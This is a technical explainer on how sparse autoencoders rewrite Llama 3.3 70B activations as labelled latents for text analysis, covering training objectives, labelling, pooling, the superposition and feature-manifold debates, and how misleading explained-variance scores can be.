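# Sparse autoencoders as approximations of language model representations: which properties of text they capture

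## How a sparse autoencoder turns text into labelled dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active units. The units come from a large fixed set, tens of thousands or even millions, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a mention of a bridge, a legal phrase or a sarcastic remark. Researchers first built SAEs for language models to study the models themselves. In the 2025 post *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick Jiang, Lily Sun, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda used them to study text. They passed documents through a language model, recorded which SAE units became active, and treated the record as a description of the documents. They argued that this description covers more than a text's topic, because the units approximate model representations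 that also encode linguistic and conceptual information. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) expanded the post into a set of tools with more tests.

Several steps lie between a document and its list of labelled units, and each can lose or distort something.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's vector, based partly on earlier tokens. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.3 70B, the open Meta model that Jiang and colleagues used, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

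By the middle layers, an activation holds much more than the identity of its token. In the sentence "Is the dog asleep?", the activation on "dog" can reflect that a question has begun, since "Is the" came earlier, but it cannot reflect "asleep", because information in models of this kind flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

No single number in the vector stands for "dog" or "question". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

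### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. An SAE typically has more units than its input has numbers. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can work provided that only a few units are nonzero at a time. The intuition is that a large body of text spans many concepts, while any one piece contains few.

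The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for every unit, or latent:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well **x** matches one latent. In its simplest form (ReLU), σ replaces negative results with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. The full set of latents is called the dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two equations, so the basic design has stayed the same through several rounds of changes to σ and to the training.

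Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The second part of the loss, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the latents multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher sets. The loss has no term for topics, grammar or meaning, and nobody supplies a list of concepts to look for.

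A toy example with a three-dimensional activation and five latents shows how the two parts conflict. Suppose the activation on "dog" is (4.0, 0.3, 2.0). For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the decoder bias is zero. The encoder bias is −0.5 for every latent in the ReLU version and zero in the other version.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | Strength under ReLU | Strength under TopK, k = 2 |
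|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −2.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Under ReLU, latents 1 and 3 are active and the reconstruction is (3.5, 0, 1.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.59. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5.0 and the loss is 5.59. Strengths of 4.0 and 2.0 would cut the error to 0.09, but the penalty would rise to 6.0 and the loss to 6.09. So training produces strengths that are too small and drops the 0.3 in the middle, which might have been noise or a faint trace of something real.

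The penalty is needed because the same vector can be reconstructed exactly in many ways when there are five directions in three dimensions. Strengths of 4.0, 0.3 and 2.0 on latents 1, 2 and 3 rebuild it perfectly, and so do 4.225, 2.0 and 0.375 on latents 1, 3 and 4. Reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer either. More generally, Bricken and colleagues point out that a longer vector can be recovered from a shorter one only because the longer one is sparse.

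An SAE could also bring the L1 penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or by including that length in the penalty.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK rule, taken from earlier work on k-sparse autoencoders, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With TopK, the strengths return to 4.0 and 2.0 and the error falls to 0.09, as the last column of the table shows. But whether a latent fires then depends on how strongly the others fire, which makes it awkward to use a latent as a detector. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaces TopK with a fixed threshold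 after training, so that each latent can be computed independently.

A fixed k also gives a full stop as many latents as a dense technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by pooling the allowance across a batch of tokens. Suppose the question mark in the toy sentence has the activation (0, 0, 3.7). Two tokens at k = 2 share four places, and the four best matches are 4.0, 3.7, 2.0 and 0.3. Three belong to "dog" and one to the question mark. In the paper's test on GPT-2 Small, a BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. L0, the standard measure of sparsity, is therefore the mean number of latents active per token.

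### From a one-layer model to Llama 3.3 70B

The mathematics comes from sparse dictionary learning, which dates back to the 1990s. Work applying it to language models grew quickly from autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Weeks later Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a one-layer model, trained on 8 billion activations. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions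 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images, and others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. Larger SAEs had more dead latents, and about 65% of those in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, soon reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

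These early papers call the latents "features". That word implies that each latent matches a unit the model uses, which is disputed, so "latent" is the safer term.

Jiang and colleagues use a smaller SAE from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Goodfire trained it on layer 50 activations from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, using text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The dictionary has 65,536 latents, eight for every number in the activation. The average L0 is 121, so a typical token activates under 0.2% of the latents.

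*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), Goodfire's own account, reports a surprisingly broad dictionary from training on chat. It describes clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics and programming, others for fine distinctions between types of behaviour, and a large one for sounds and written characters. A map of clusters gives only a first impression, but this one includes properties of text other than its topic.

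Two details of this SAE are unclear. The first is the training recipe. Jiang and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, it is a BatchTopK SAE. But Goodfire said in its release announcement that it started from an April 2024 update from Anthropic, which describes the ReLU recipe with an L1 penalty. Goodfire may well have changed the recipe after that, so it is hard to know whether the strengths in this SAE suffer from the shrinkage in the toy example.

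The second is that some latents have no label. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 latents, leaving 4,015, or about 6%, without one. They suggest that Goodfire's removal of harmful latents may explain the missing descriptions. McGrath and colleagues put the removals, including dead latents, at roughly 3.5% of the dictionary, which would account for a little over half of the gaps. The rest are unexplained, but because Goodfire removed harmful latents, the gaps are not random. Someone using this SAE to sort violent or criminal content would lack some of the most relevant entries.

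### Writing the labels

A trained SAE gives each latent an index number, a direction and a strength on every token, but no name. Reading examples for 65,536 latents by hand is impractical, so researchers use another language model to read the examples and name the latents.

Jiang and colleagues give that model ten passages in which the latent fires and ten in which it does not, and ask for a short phrase that fits the first group and not the second. The non-activating passages help rule out labels that are too broad. If a latent fires on questions about dogs and every example is a chat message, then "chat message", "question", "dogs" and "question about dogs" all fit the activating passages. Non-activating chat messages that ask about cats rule out the first two labels, and statements about dogs rule out the third.

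When they relabel a latent, they also mark the exact tokens on which it fired. They instruct the labelling model to study the text before the marks as well, since the latent may respond to a pattern that began earlier. They ask for the single most specific property that fits.

The procedure follows *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Llama 3.1 70B was given 40 activating passages for each latent, sampled across the range from weak to strong activations, along with the activation strengths. Each passage was 32 tokens long, which suits a latent for apostrophes or for a city. Such short passages would probably produce a poor label for a latent that tracks the shape of an argument over several paragraphs, and the paper predicts this weakness for any latent that stays active over longer contexts. The method is therefore most likely to mislabel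 the more abstract properties.

A label is a guess from a handful of examples, and its accuracy varies. Different latents can also have the same label. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* counts 537 latents with the label "Offensive request from the user".

### From tokens to documents

The steps so far work on one token at a time, but comparing documents requires a single vector for each document. Jiang and colleagues get this vector by max-pooling, which means taking each latent's highest strength anywhere in the document. In the toy sentence, the ReLU version gives (3.5, 0, 1.5, 0, 0) on "dog" and (0, 0, 3.2, 0, 0) on the question mark. Taking the larger value for each latent gives (3.5, 0, 3.2, 0, 0). If latent 1 has the label "mentions of dogs" and latent 3 the label "questions", this vector shows that the sentence mentions dogs and is a question. The pooled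 vector is called an SAE embedding, and for the Goodfire SAE it has 65,536 dimensions.

SAE embeddings are much less sparse than the token vectors behind them. With an average of 121 active latents per token, a 500-token document produces about 60,000 activations. Many of these are repeats of the same latents, but the document still activates far more than 121 distinct ones.

The model that supplies the activations, which Jiang and colleagues call the reader model, need not have written the text. They pass answers from Grok-4 or GPT-5 through Llama 3.3 70B and record Llama's activations, so one SAE works for text from any source. The embedding therefore reflects how Llama represents a passage and does not directly show what happened inside Grok-4 when it produced the words. Goodfire's interface limited them to texts under 2,048 tokens.

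The usual alternative is a dense embedding, which also turns a document into one vector. Jiang and colleagues use embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as their main comparison. Developers train dense embedding models to place similar texts close together, so the distance between two vectors reflects how similar the texts are. The individual dimensions have no labels, so someone who wants to group documents by tone and ignore their subject cannot simply pick out the tone dimensions. With an SAE embedding, they can search the labels for "tone" and drop everything else. However, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, SAEs are not trained to make distance reflect similarity, and they cost more to run.

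Dense models also tend to combine tokens differently. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists several widely used models that average over all tokens, and argues that averaging inevitably dilutes the content of a text with many sentences. For example, if a latent fires only once in a 1,000-token report, at a strength of 5.0 on a sarcastic aside, max-pooling gives 5.0 and averaging gives 0.005.

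Dense embeddings may capture brief or local properties better than those two numbers suggest, because their token vectors already contain information from the rest of the document, and training can teach the model to spread whatever matters across many tokens before averaging them. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a report on a small embedding model from Google, averaging beat the alternatives, including a scheme that learned how much weight to give each token. The dilution argument is therefore a reason to suspect that dense embeddings miss such properties, but this needs testing.

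Max-pooling also keeps a latent's false activations along with its correct ones, so a latent that is rarely wrong on individual tokens can still mark most long documents as containing its feature. Suppose a latent fires wrongly on 0.1% of tokens and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a 100-token document is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. It rises to about 63% in a 1,000-token document and about 87% at the 2,048-token limit.

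Real errors tend to cluster, since a phrase that triggers one misfire often recurs in the same document, and this somewhat lowers the share of documents wrongly marked. Activation strength also helps to identify weak misfires, because a 0.4 stands out from a genuine 5.0. But for some purposes Jiang and colleagues binarise the embedding, keeping only whether each latent fired, so the two values count the same. The share also depends on how many activated tokens a document needs in order to count. The rule in the body of their paper is more than one, while the rule in an appendix is at least one. For the imaginary latent above, the stricter rule would cut the share of 1,000-token documents wrongly marked from 63% to about 26%.

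Differences in document length can be mistaken for differences in content. If one collection has documents of 1,000 tokens and another has documents of 100, this latent will appear 53 percentage points more common in the first, even with no difference in content.

Some researchers add up the activations instead. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) sums them over transcripts of company earnings calls, up to 20,000 tokens each. *Latent Terms* (2026), which applies SAEs to the token vectors of a retrieval model, compared the two methods and found the maximum slightly but consistently worse. It attributes the difference to the maximum discarding repeated weaker activations, which are also evidence. This result comes from document search, where a recurring term usually indicates relevance, and may not hold for a property that appears only once in a text. Sums also increase with document length, even when the rate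 of firing stays the same.

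## Why the latents should capture more than topic: the argument and its assumptions

*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* gives its reason for looking beyond topic in a single sentence, which Jiang and colleagues call an intuition before they move on to experiments. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The reader model's activations encode grammar, style and abstract concepts as well as topic.
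2. An SAE approximates those activations.
3. So its latents carry grammar, style and abstract concepts too.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The second is vague, because "approximate" can mean at least four things. The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand, because an approximation can be close overall and still miss the property someone is looking for. For example, a blurred photograph of a printed page may closely match the original pixel by pixel but be unreadable.

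### What the activations encode

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of text from activations. In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT, a language model from Google, and could predict parts of speech, sentence structure and which phrases referred to the same thing. That year John Hewitt and Christopher Manning also found a linear transformation of BERT's vectors under which the squared distance between two words roughly matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Unlike Llama, though, BERT uses the words after each token as well as those before it.

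More recent work covers models like Llama. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models, probes trained on the activation at the final full stop identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" have the same words and the same topic, so the activation must encode more than words and topic.

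A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Zhang and McCoy also copied activations from one sentence into the model's processing of another, and this could change which person the model named as the subject. At least some of the grammatical information therefore affects the output. Whether the model uses the information matters less for analysing text than for studying the model, because a search for passive sentences works as long as the information is there.

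The post's actual phrase is "beyond semantics", which could mislead a linguist. Linguists use "semantics" for meaning in general, including negation, tense and who did what to whom, but Jiang and colleagues use it for what dense embeddings track, which is roughly what a text is about. When they searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a document about loops, while SAE embeddings returned a document that was stuck in one. They don't use the word strictly, since the 2026 paper also describes each label as a "semantic property".

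### Four meanings of "approximate"

| Meaning | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical closeness | The reconstruction is near the original activation | Measure the squared error or explained variance |
| Preserved behaviour | The model predicts the same text when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Compare its predictions before and after |
| Shared units | The latents are the units that the model itself uses | Compare latents with known units, or intervene on them |
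| Readability | Someone can tell from the latents whether a text has a given property | Check latents or probes against labelled texts |

The effect of a reconstruction error on the model's output depends on the error's direction as well as its size. A small error can change the output if it lies in a direction that later layers use, while even a large error does no harm if it lies only in directions they don't use.

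Preserved behaviour is also weak evidence that an SAE and the model share the same units. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that if an SAE captured only half of a model's features, or only a tenth, the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, might still rise by only a small fraction of a unit. On the usual linear scale, this rise looks less serious than it is, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much greater loss of ability than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

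A close reconstruction also doesn't determine which latents are active. The toy activation in the previous section had two exact reconstructions, one from latents 1, 2 and 3 and the other from latents 1, 3 and 4. Zhang and McCoy found a related gap in trained SAEs by measuring how often a latent fired more strongly on sentences with a given word in a given position, such as "actor" as the subject, than on sentences without it. On ModernBERT, an embedding model, an ordinary TopK SAE reproduced 98.0% of the variance and scored 72.5% on this test. An SAE also trained to match the word-position pairs reproduced slightly less of the variance, 96.8%, but scored 99.99%. The ordinary SAEs scored much higher on the three language models, at 94% to 98%, which is encouraging for Jiang and colleagues, who use a language model's activations.

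Shared units and readability are also independent of each other. A latent that reliably fires on sarcasm is useful for finding sarcastic reviews even if the model has no sarcasm unit, and a model could have real units that no person can name. Lewis Smith, who co-wrote the 2025 post, drew this distinction in the discussion of his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In a later review of the essay, he saw SAEs as useful for approximation and exploration, and no longer for "a search for the 'ground truth' variables of the model".

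So the conclusion requires only one of the four, readability. Shared units would explain why latents are readable, and numerical closeness gives some reason to expect that they are, but a dictionary could be useful for text analysis without either.

Some properties may be harder to read from the latents than others, however. A classifier with access to all 65,536 latents might detect formal writing from a faint pattern across thousands of them. Jiang and colleagues need the property to appear in latents with matching labels, because their users choose latents by label. If formality is spread over thousands of latents with labels about contracts, titles and punctuation, the information is present, but a person searching the labels for "formal tone" will miss most of it.

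### What the encoder can lose

The encoder computes every latent from the activation alone, so the latents cannot hold information about the text that the activations lack. Pooling over the document does not change this. An SAE can make a property easier to find by giving it its own number and label, but if the reader model's activations do not represent a pun, no dictionary trained on them will capture it.

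Encoding can lose information, though. In the toy example, the activations (4.0, 0.3, 2.0) and (4.0, 0, 2.0) produce the same latents under both ReLU and TopK. If the 0.3 marked the past tense, nobody could recover the tense from the latents. Whether real SAEs lose grammar or tone this way depends on how the language model stores them and on which losses of information the training objective penalizes.

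### The superposition hypothesis

*Llama Scope* (2024) breaks the superposition hypothesis into three assumptions: features are directions, with length representing strength (linearity); only a few features are active at a time (sparsity); and there are more features than dimensions (overcompleteness).

The geometry explains why the last two go together. A space of 8,192 dimensions has at most 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activation space typically have an inner product of about ±0.011 (1/√8,192), where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Suppose the model has 65,536 features with random directions, and 121 of them, the average L0 of the Goodfire SAE, are active at a strength of 1. The inner product of the activation with one active feature's direction is then the correct value of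 1, plus noise of about 0.12 from the other 120. If all 65,536 were active at once, the noise would be about 2.8, nearly three times the signal.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks whose features the researchers had chosen. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. The paper suggested that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", where each feature has its own neuron.

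Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, connect the hypothesis to an older definition by Paul Smolensky, under which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. In an image model, they found that the vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball added up to roughly the vector for a picture of both. They also draw on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies when it is possible to recover a long sparse vector from a shorter one. Those results concern an ideal search for the right sparse vector. An SAE's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, so it can fail even where recovery is possible.

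The mathematics is the same for a direction that represents "dogs" as for one that represents "question" or "apologetic tone", which supports Jiang and colleagues. If the model stores tone as a direction, an SAE can find it in the same way as it finds a topic. But the toy networks cannot show that real models do this, because, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes, the setup assumed that features are directions. Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the weak version of this assumption, that some features are directions, well supported, and the strong version, that all features are, "much more speculative". The weak version is enough for text analysis if the properties someone wants are among those stored as directions.

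Some loss also happens before the SAE is applied. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition as packing in more features than can fit without interfering with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a frequent feature interferes with others on many examples, so training tends to give it a cleaner direction, while rare features can be packed close together with little error because they seldom occur at the same time.

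### Why common features come first

The SAE's own training objective favours common features as well. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to share out a limited number of latents. They assume that features lie at right angles and that each latent serves only one. The expected loss is then a sum over features:

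$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature *i* is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on those tokens. If feature *i* has strength *c* whenever it is present but has no latent, the reconstruction is off by *c* on those tokens, which adds $p_i c^2$ to the expected squared error.

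If a feature has strength 1 and is present on a tenth of tokens (*p* = 0.1), leaving it out adds 0.1 to the average squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a feature of the same strength that is present on one token in ten thousand (*p* = 0.0001) adds only 0.0001. The rare feature would need to be about 32 times as strong for its omission to add as much error. Each latent also adds a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, whenever it fires. In the simplest case, where every strength is 1, the net gain from adding a latent is *p*(1 − λ). An SAE with *N* latents therefore does best by covering the *N* most common features. Michaud and colleagues note that this fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries picked up rarer concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

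Grammatical properties such as plurals, past tenses and questions turn up in text on any subject, so they should get latents before most individual topics do. The same goes for common habits of style in the training data, which is chat for the Goodfire SAE. Rare abstract properties, such as an unannounced change in a word's meaning halfway through an argument, are less likely to get latents. Also, *p* is the fraction of tokens with the property, whereas a person would usually count documents. If every email in a collection is 1,000 tokens long and ends with a sarcastic sign-off that registers on a single token, the property is present in 100% of the emails but has *p* = 0.001 for the SAE.

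The calculation assigns one latent to each feature, but real dictionaries can have many latents for the same feature. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists at least 15 latents in one public SAE that fire specifically on the word "the". One possible reason is that many features are not single directions.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

The days of the week repeat in a cycle, and language models tend to arrange them in a circle. Years, temperatures, ages and colours form other curved shapes, known as manifolds, in which nearby points have similar meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. The SAE can capture the manifold with a small fixed group of latents whose strengths work together as coordinates. It can shatter the manifold into patches, with a separate latent for each, such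 as one for Monday and one for Tuesday. Or it can dilute the manifold across many overlapping latents that are neither coordinates nor clean patches.

One study trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The usual result was dilution, meaning that reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone looking for texts about the 1990s would have to combine several latents, and could easily mislabel a final-digit latent after reading ten examples.

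The paper also contains the best reply to its own objection. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must preserve the manifold's shape, because the decoder uses only the latents, though the information may be spread across many of them. The objection therefore counts against reading meaning from single latents, but not against the numerical closeness of the approximation. Jiang and colleagues partly allow for this in their search method by adding up several latents with relevant labels, which helps only if the labels are right. Bhalla and colleagues warn that people who inspect a manifold's latents one at a time may find no meaning, or a spurious one.

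Many of the properties that distinguish style from topic, such as formality and confidence, are matters of degree, and groups of latents may plausibly capture them. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents that fire together more or less often than chance would predict. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific writing. They regard this regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the pattern harder to see.

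Curved concepts could also take up latents that an SAE would otherwise use for rare ones. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, the loss of an SAE trained on points around a circle kept falling as it used more latents, each covering a smaller arc. If the loss on a common manifold keeps falling slowly enough as latents are added, the SAE can reduce its total loss more by adding latents there than by representing thousands of rare features. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is not known whether this happens in practice. When the toy points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real activations may well do, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

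### Who did what to whom

Another difficulty, raised by Zhang and McCoy, is that if an activation were a plain sum of concepts, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same activation, because both contain an actor, a chef and an act of seeing. The obvious fix is a separate concept for each word in each grammatical position, such as "actor as subject", which requires 159 concepts in their experiment. They call the number needed for ordinary language "hopelessly large". Even 50,000 words in 20 grammatical positions would need a million concepts, about 15 times the size of the Goodfire dictionary.

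Their alternative, also from Smolensky, stores a word (the filler) and its position (the role) as two vectors and multiplies them:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which turns two vectors into a table of all the products of their entries. Let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), and let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

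$$\text{actor sees chef} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{chef sees actor} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The word vectors alone add up to (1, 1) in both cases, but the tables differ. Multiplying the first table by the subject vector gives (1, 0), the vector for the actor. A model that works like this needs one vector per word and one per position, and can represent combinations that were not in its training data.

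SAEs can still represent some grammar. Zhang and McCoy built SAEs directly from their filler-role equations, with one latent for each word-position pair. On average these reproduced 96% of the variance, and they scored between 95% and 99.98% on the test of whether latents match the pairs. So an SAE can represent who did what to whom when there are 159 pairs to cover. With a million pairs, the frequency calculation suggests that common words and common positions will get separate latents, and most combinations will get none. Max-pooling loses further information because it discards the token on which each latent fired. An SAE embedding could therefore show that a text mentions an actor and a chef and has a subject and an object, without showing which is the subject. Grammatical properties that amount to a single fact about a text, such as that it contains a passive, are much more likely to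 be captured.

### Context that builds up over a text

An SAE's training loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that links the latents on one token to those on the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this loss implicitly assumes that the concepts on each token are drawn independently, and that about as many are needed at the end of a text as at the beginning. Neither assumption holds for language. In the two models they examined, the preceding tokens accounted for up to about 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations grew more complex as a text went on.

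To see what is lost under this assumption, the researchers built an alternative that first predicts as much of an activation as it can from the context, then applies a sparse code to the remainder. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this method and the best standard SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well, both explaining 79% of the variance on web text. But they represented different things. The researchers separated the slowly changing part of the activations from the fast-changing part and measured each code's similarity to both, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, while the context-based code scored 0.75 for the slow part.

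In stories, the context-based code grouped tokens by event, whereas standard SAEs grouped them mainly by word. The researchers also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. The context-based code linked the words consistently with the correct reading, while the standard SAEs followed the misleading one.

This is the most awkward theoretical objection for Jiang and colleagues, because tone, genre and the structure of an argument all change slowly. The equal reconstruction scores show that numerical closeness does not reveal the problem. But the objection is less damaging to their method than it may seem. The independence assumption means that training does not reward a latent for staying active through a sarcastic passage. A latent could still do so, and the activation on each token already contains information about the context. Lubana and colleagues compared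 whole codes from one token to another, so their results do not rule out individual latents that follow an event or a tone. A document embedding requires even less, since a latent only has to fire once. The objection is strongest for properties that depend on how a text develops, such as a story's sequence of events, because these may not appear in any single token and max-pooling discards the order.

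### A testable theory of atomic features

The objections so far all suggest that latents are a somewhat arbitrary way of dividing up the activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view and derive predictions from it. They postulate that a model's representation of a text is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where the columns of *A* are the directions of a fixed set of "atoms" and *z*(*x*) has at most *K* nonzero entries. If texts are varied enough to combine the atoms in every way, they prove that this set is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes every text exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries.

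They explain the pressure towards atoms with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would save effort at first. But describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

Their second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. It guarantees that an SAE with *m* latents and suitable sparsity recovers any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms ranked below the *m*th. This result is similar to the *p*·*c*² calculation but more rigorous. The guarantee is modest. If the frequency of the *i*th most common atom falls as 1/*i*², it covers a number of atoms proportional to √*m*, which is 256 for the Goodfire dictionary. In simulations, however, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share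 of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

If the theory is right, small dictionaries should share many features with larger ones, dictionaries trained on different data should overlap, and large enough dictionaries should contain both broad features and their narrower variants. SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across different training data, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in a dataset. The two largest sizes recovered both broad and narrow features best.

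Smith said in the discussion of his 2024 essay that he knew of no evidence, even from toy models, that large or well-tuned SAEs converge on one true set of features. These results are some evidence that they do. They do not show that every feature is an atom, since roughly 30% of the directions had no lasting match, and Bhalla and colleagues can explain such instability as different ways of dividing up the same curved shape. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, whereas Jiang and colleagues use activations on single tokens. Two of the three hierarchies tested were about subject matter (places and species) and the third was about the first letters of words, so the results are little evidence about tone or reasoning. If the pattern holds for token activations, two people with differently trained SAEs should agree on the common properties of a collection of texts and disagree mostly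 about the rare ones.

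## How closely reconstructions match the model's own activations

There are standard measurements for two of the four meanings of "approximate": numerical closeness and preserved behaviour. Scores on both can look excellent even when the reconstruction is missing a substantial part of the activation.

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares an SAE with the laziest possible reconstruction, which gives every token the same average activation. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the usual formula:

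$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

Here *i* runs over the tokens and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the lazy one scores 0.

An SAE can have a high explained variance and still lose everything in one dimension of the activations. In the earlier toy example, "dog" was (4.0, 0.3, 2.0) and the question mark was (0, 0, 3.7). Their mean is (2.0, 0.15, 2.85), and their squared distances from it add up to 9.49. A TopK SAE with k = 2 rebuilds the question mark exactly and misses only the 0.3 on "dog", which is the only nonzero value in the second dimension. The squared error is 0.09, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.09/9.49, or 99.1%.

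Something similar happens in real models, because a few numbers in their activations are enormous. These "massive activations" appear in a handful of dimensions on a handful of tokens, often the first token of a text, and can have little to do with what the text says. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. SAEs reproduce that direction almost perfectly, so they score well however badly they reproduce the rest. If the direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

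$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w_1}$$

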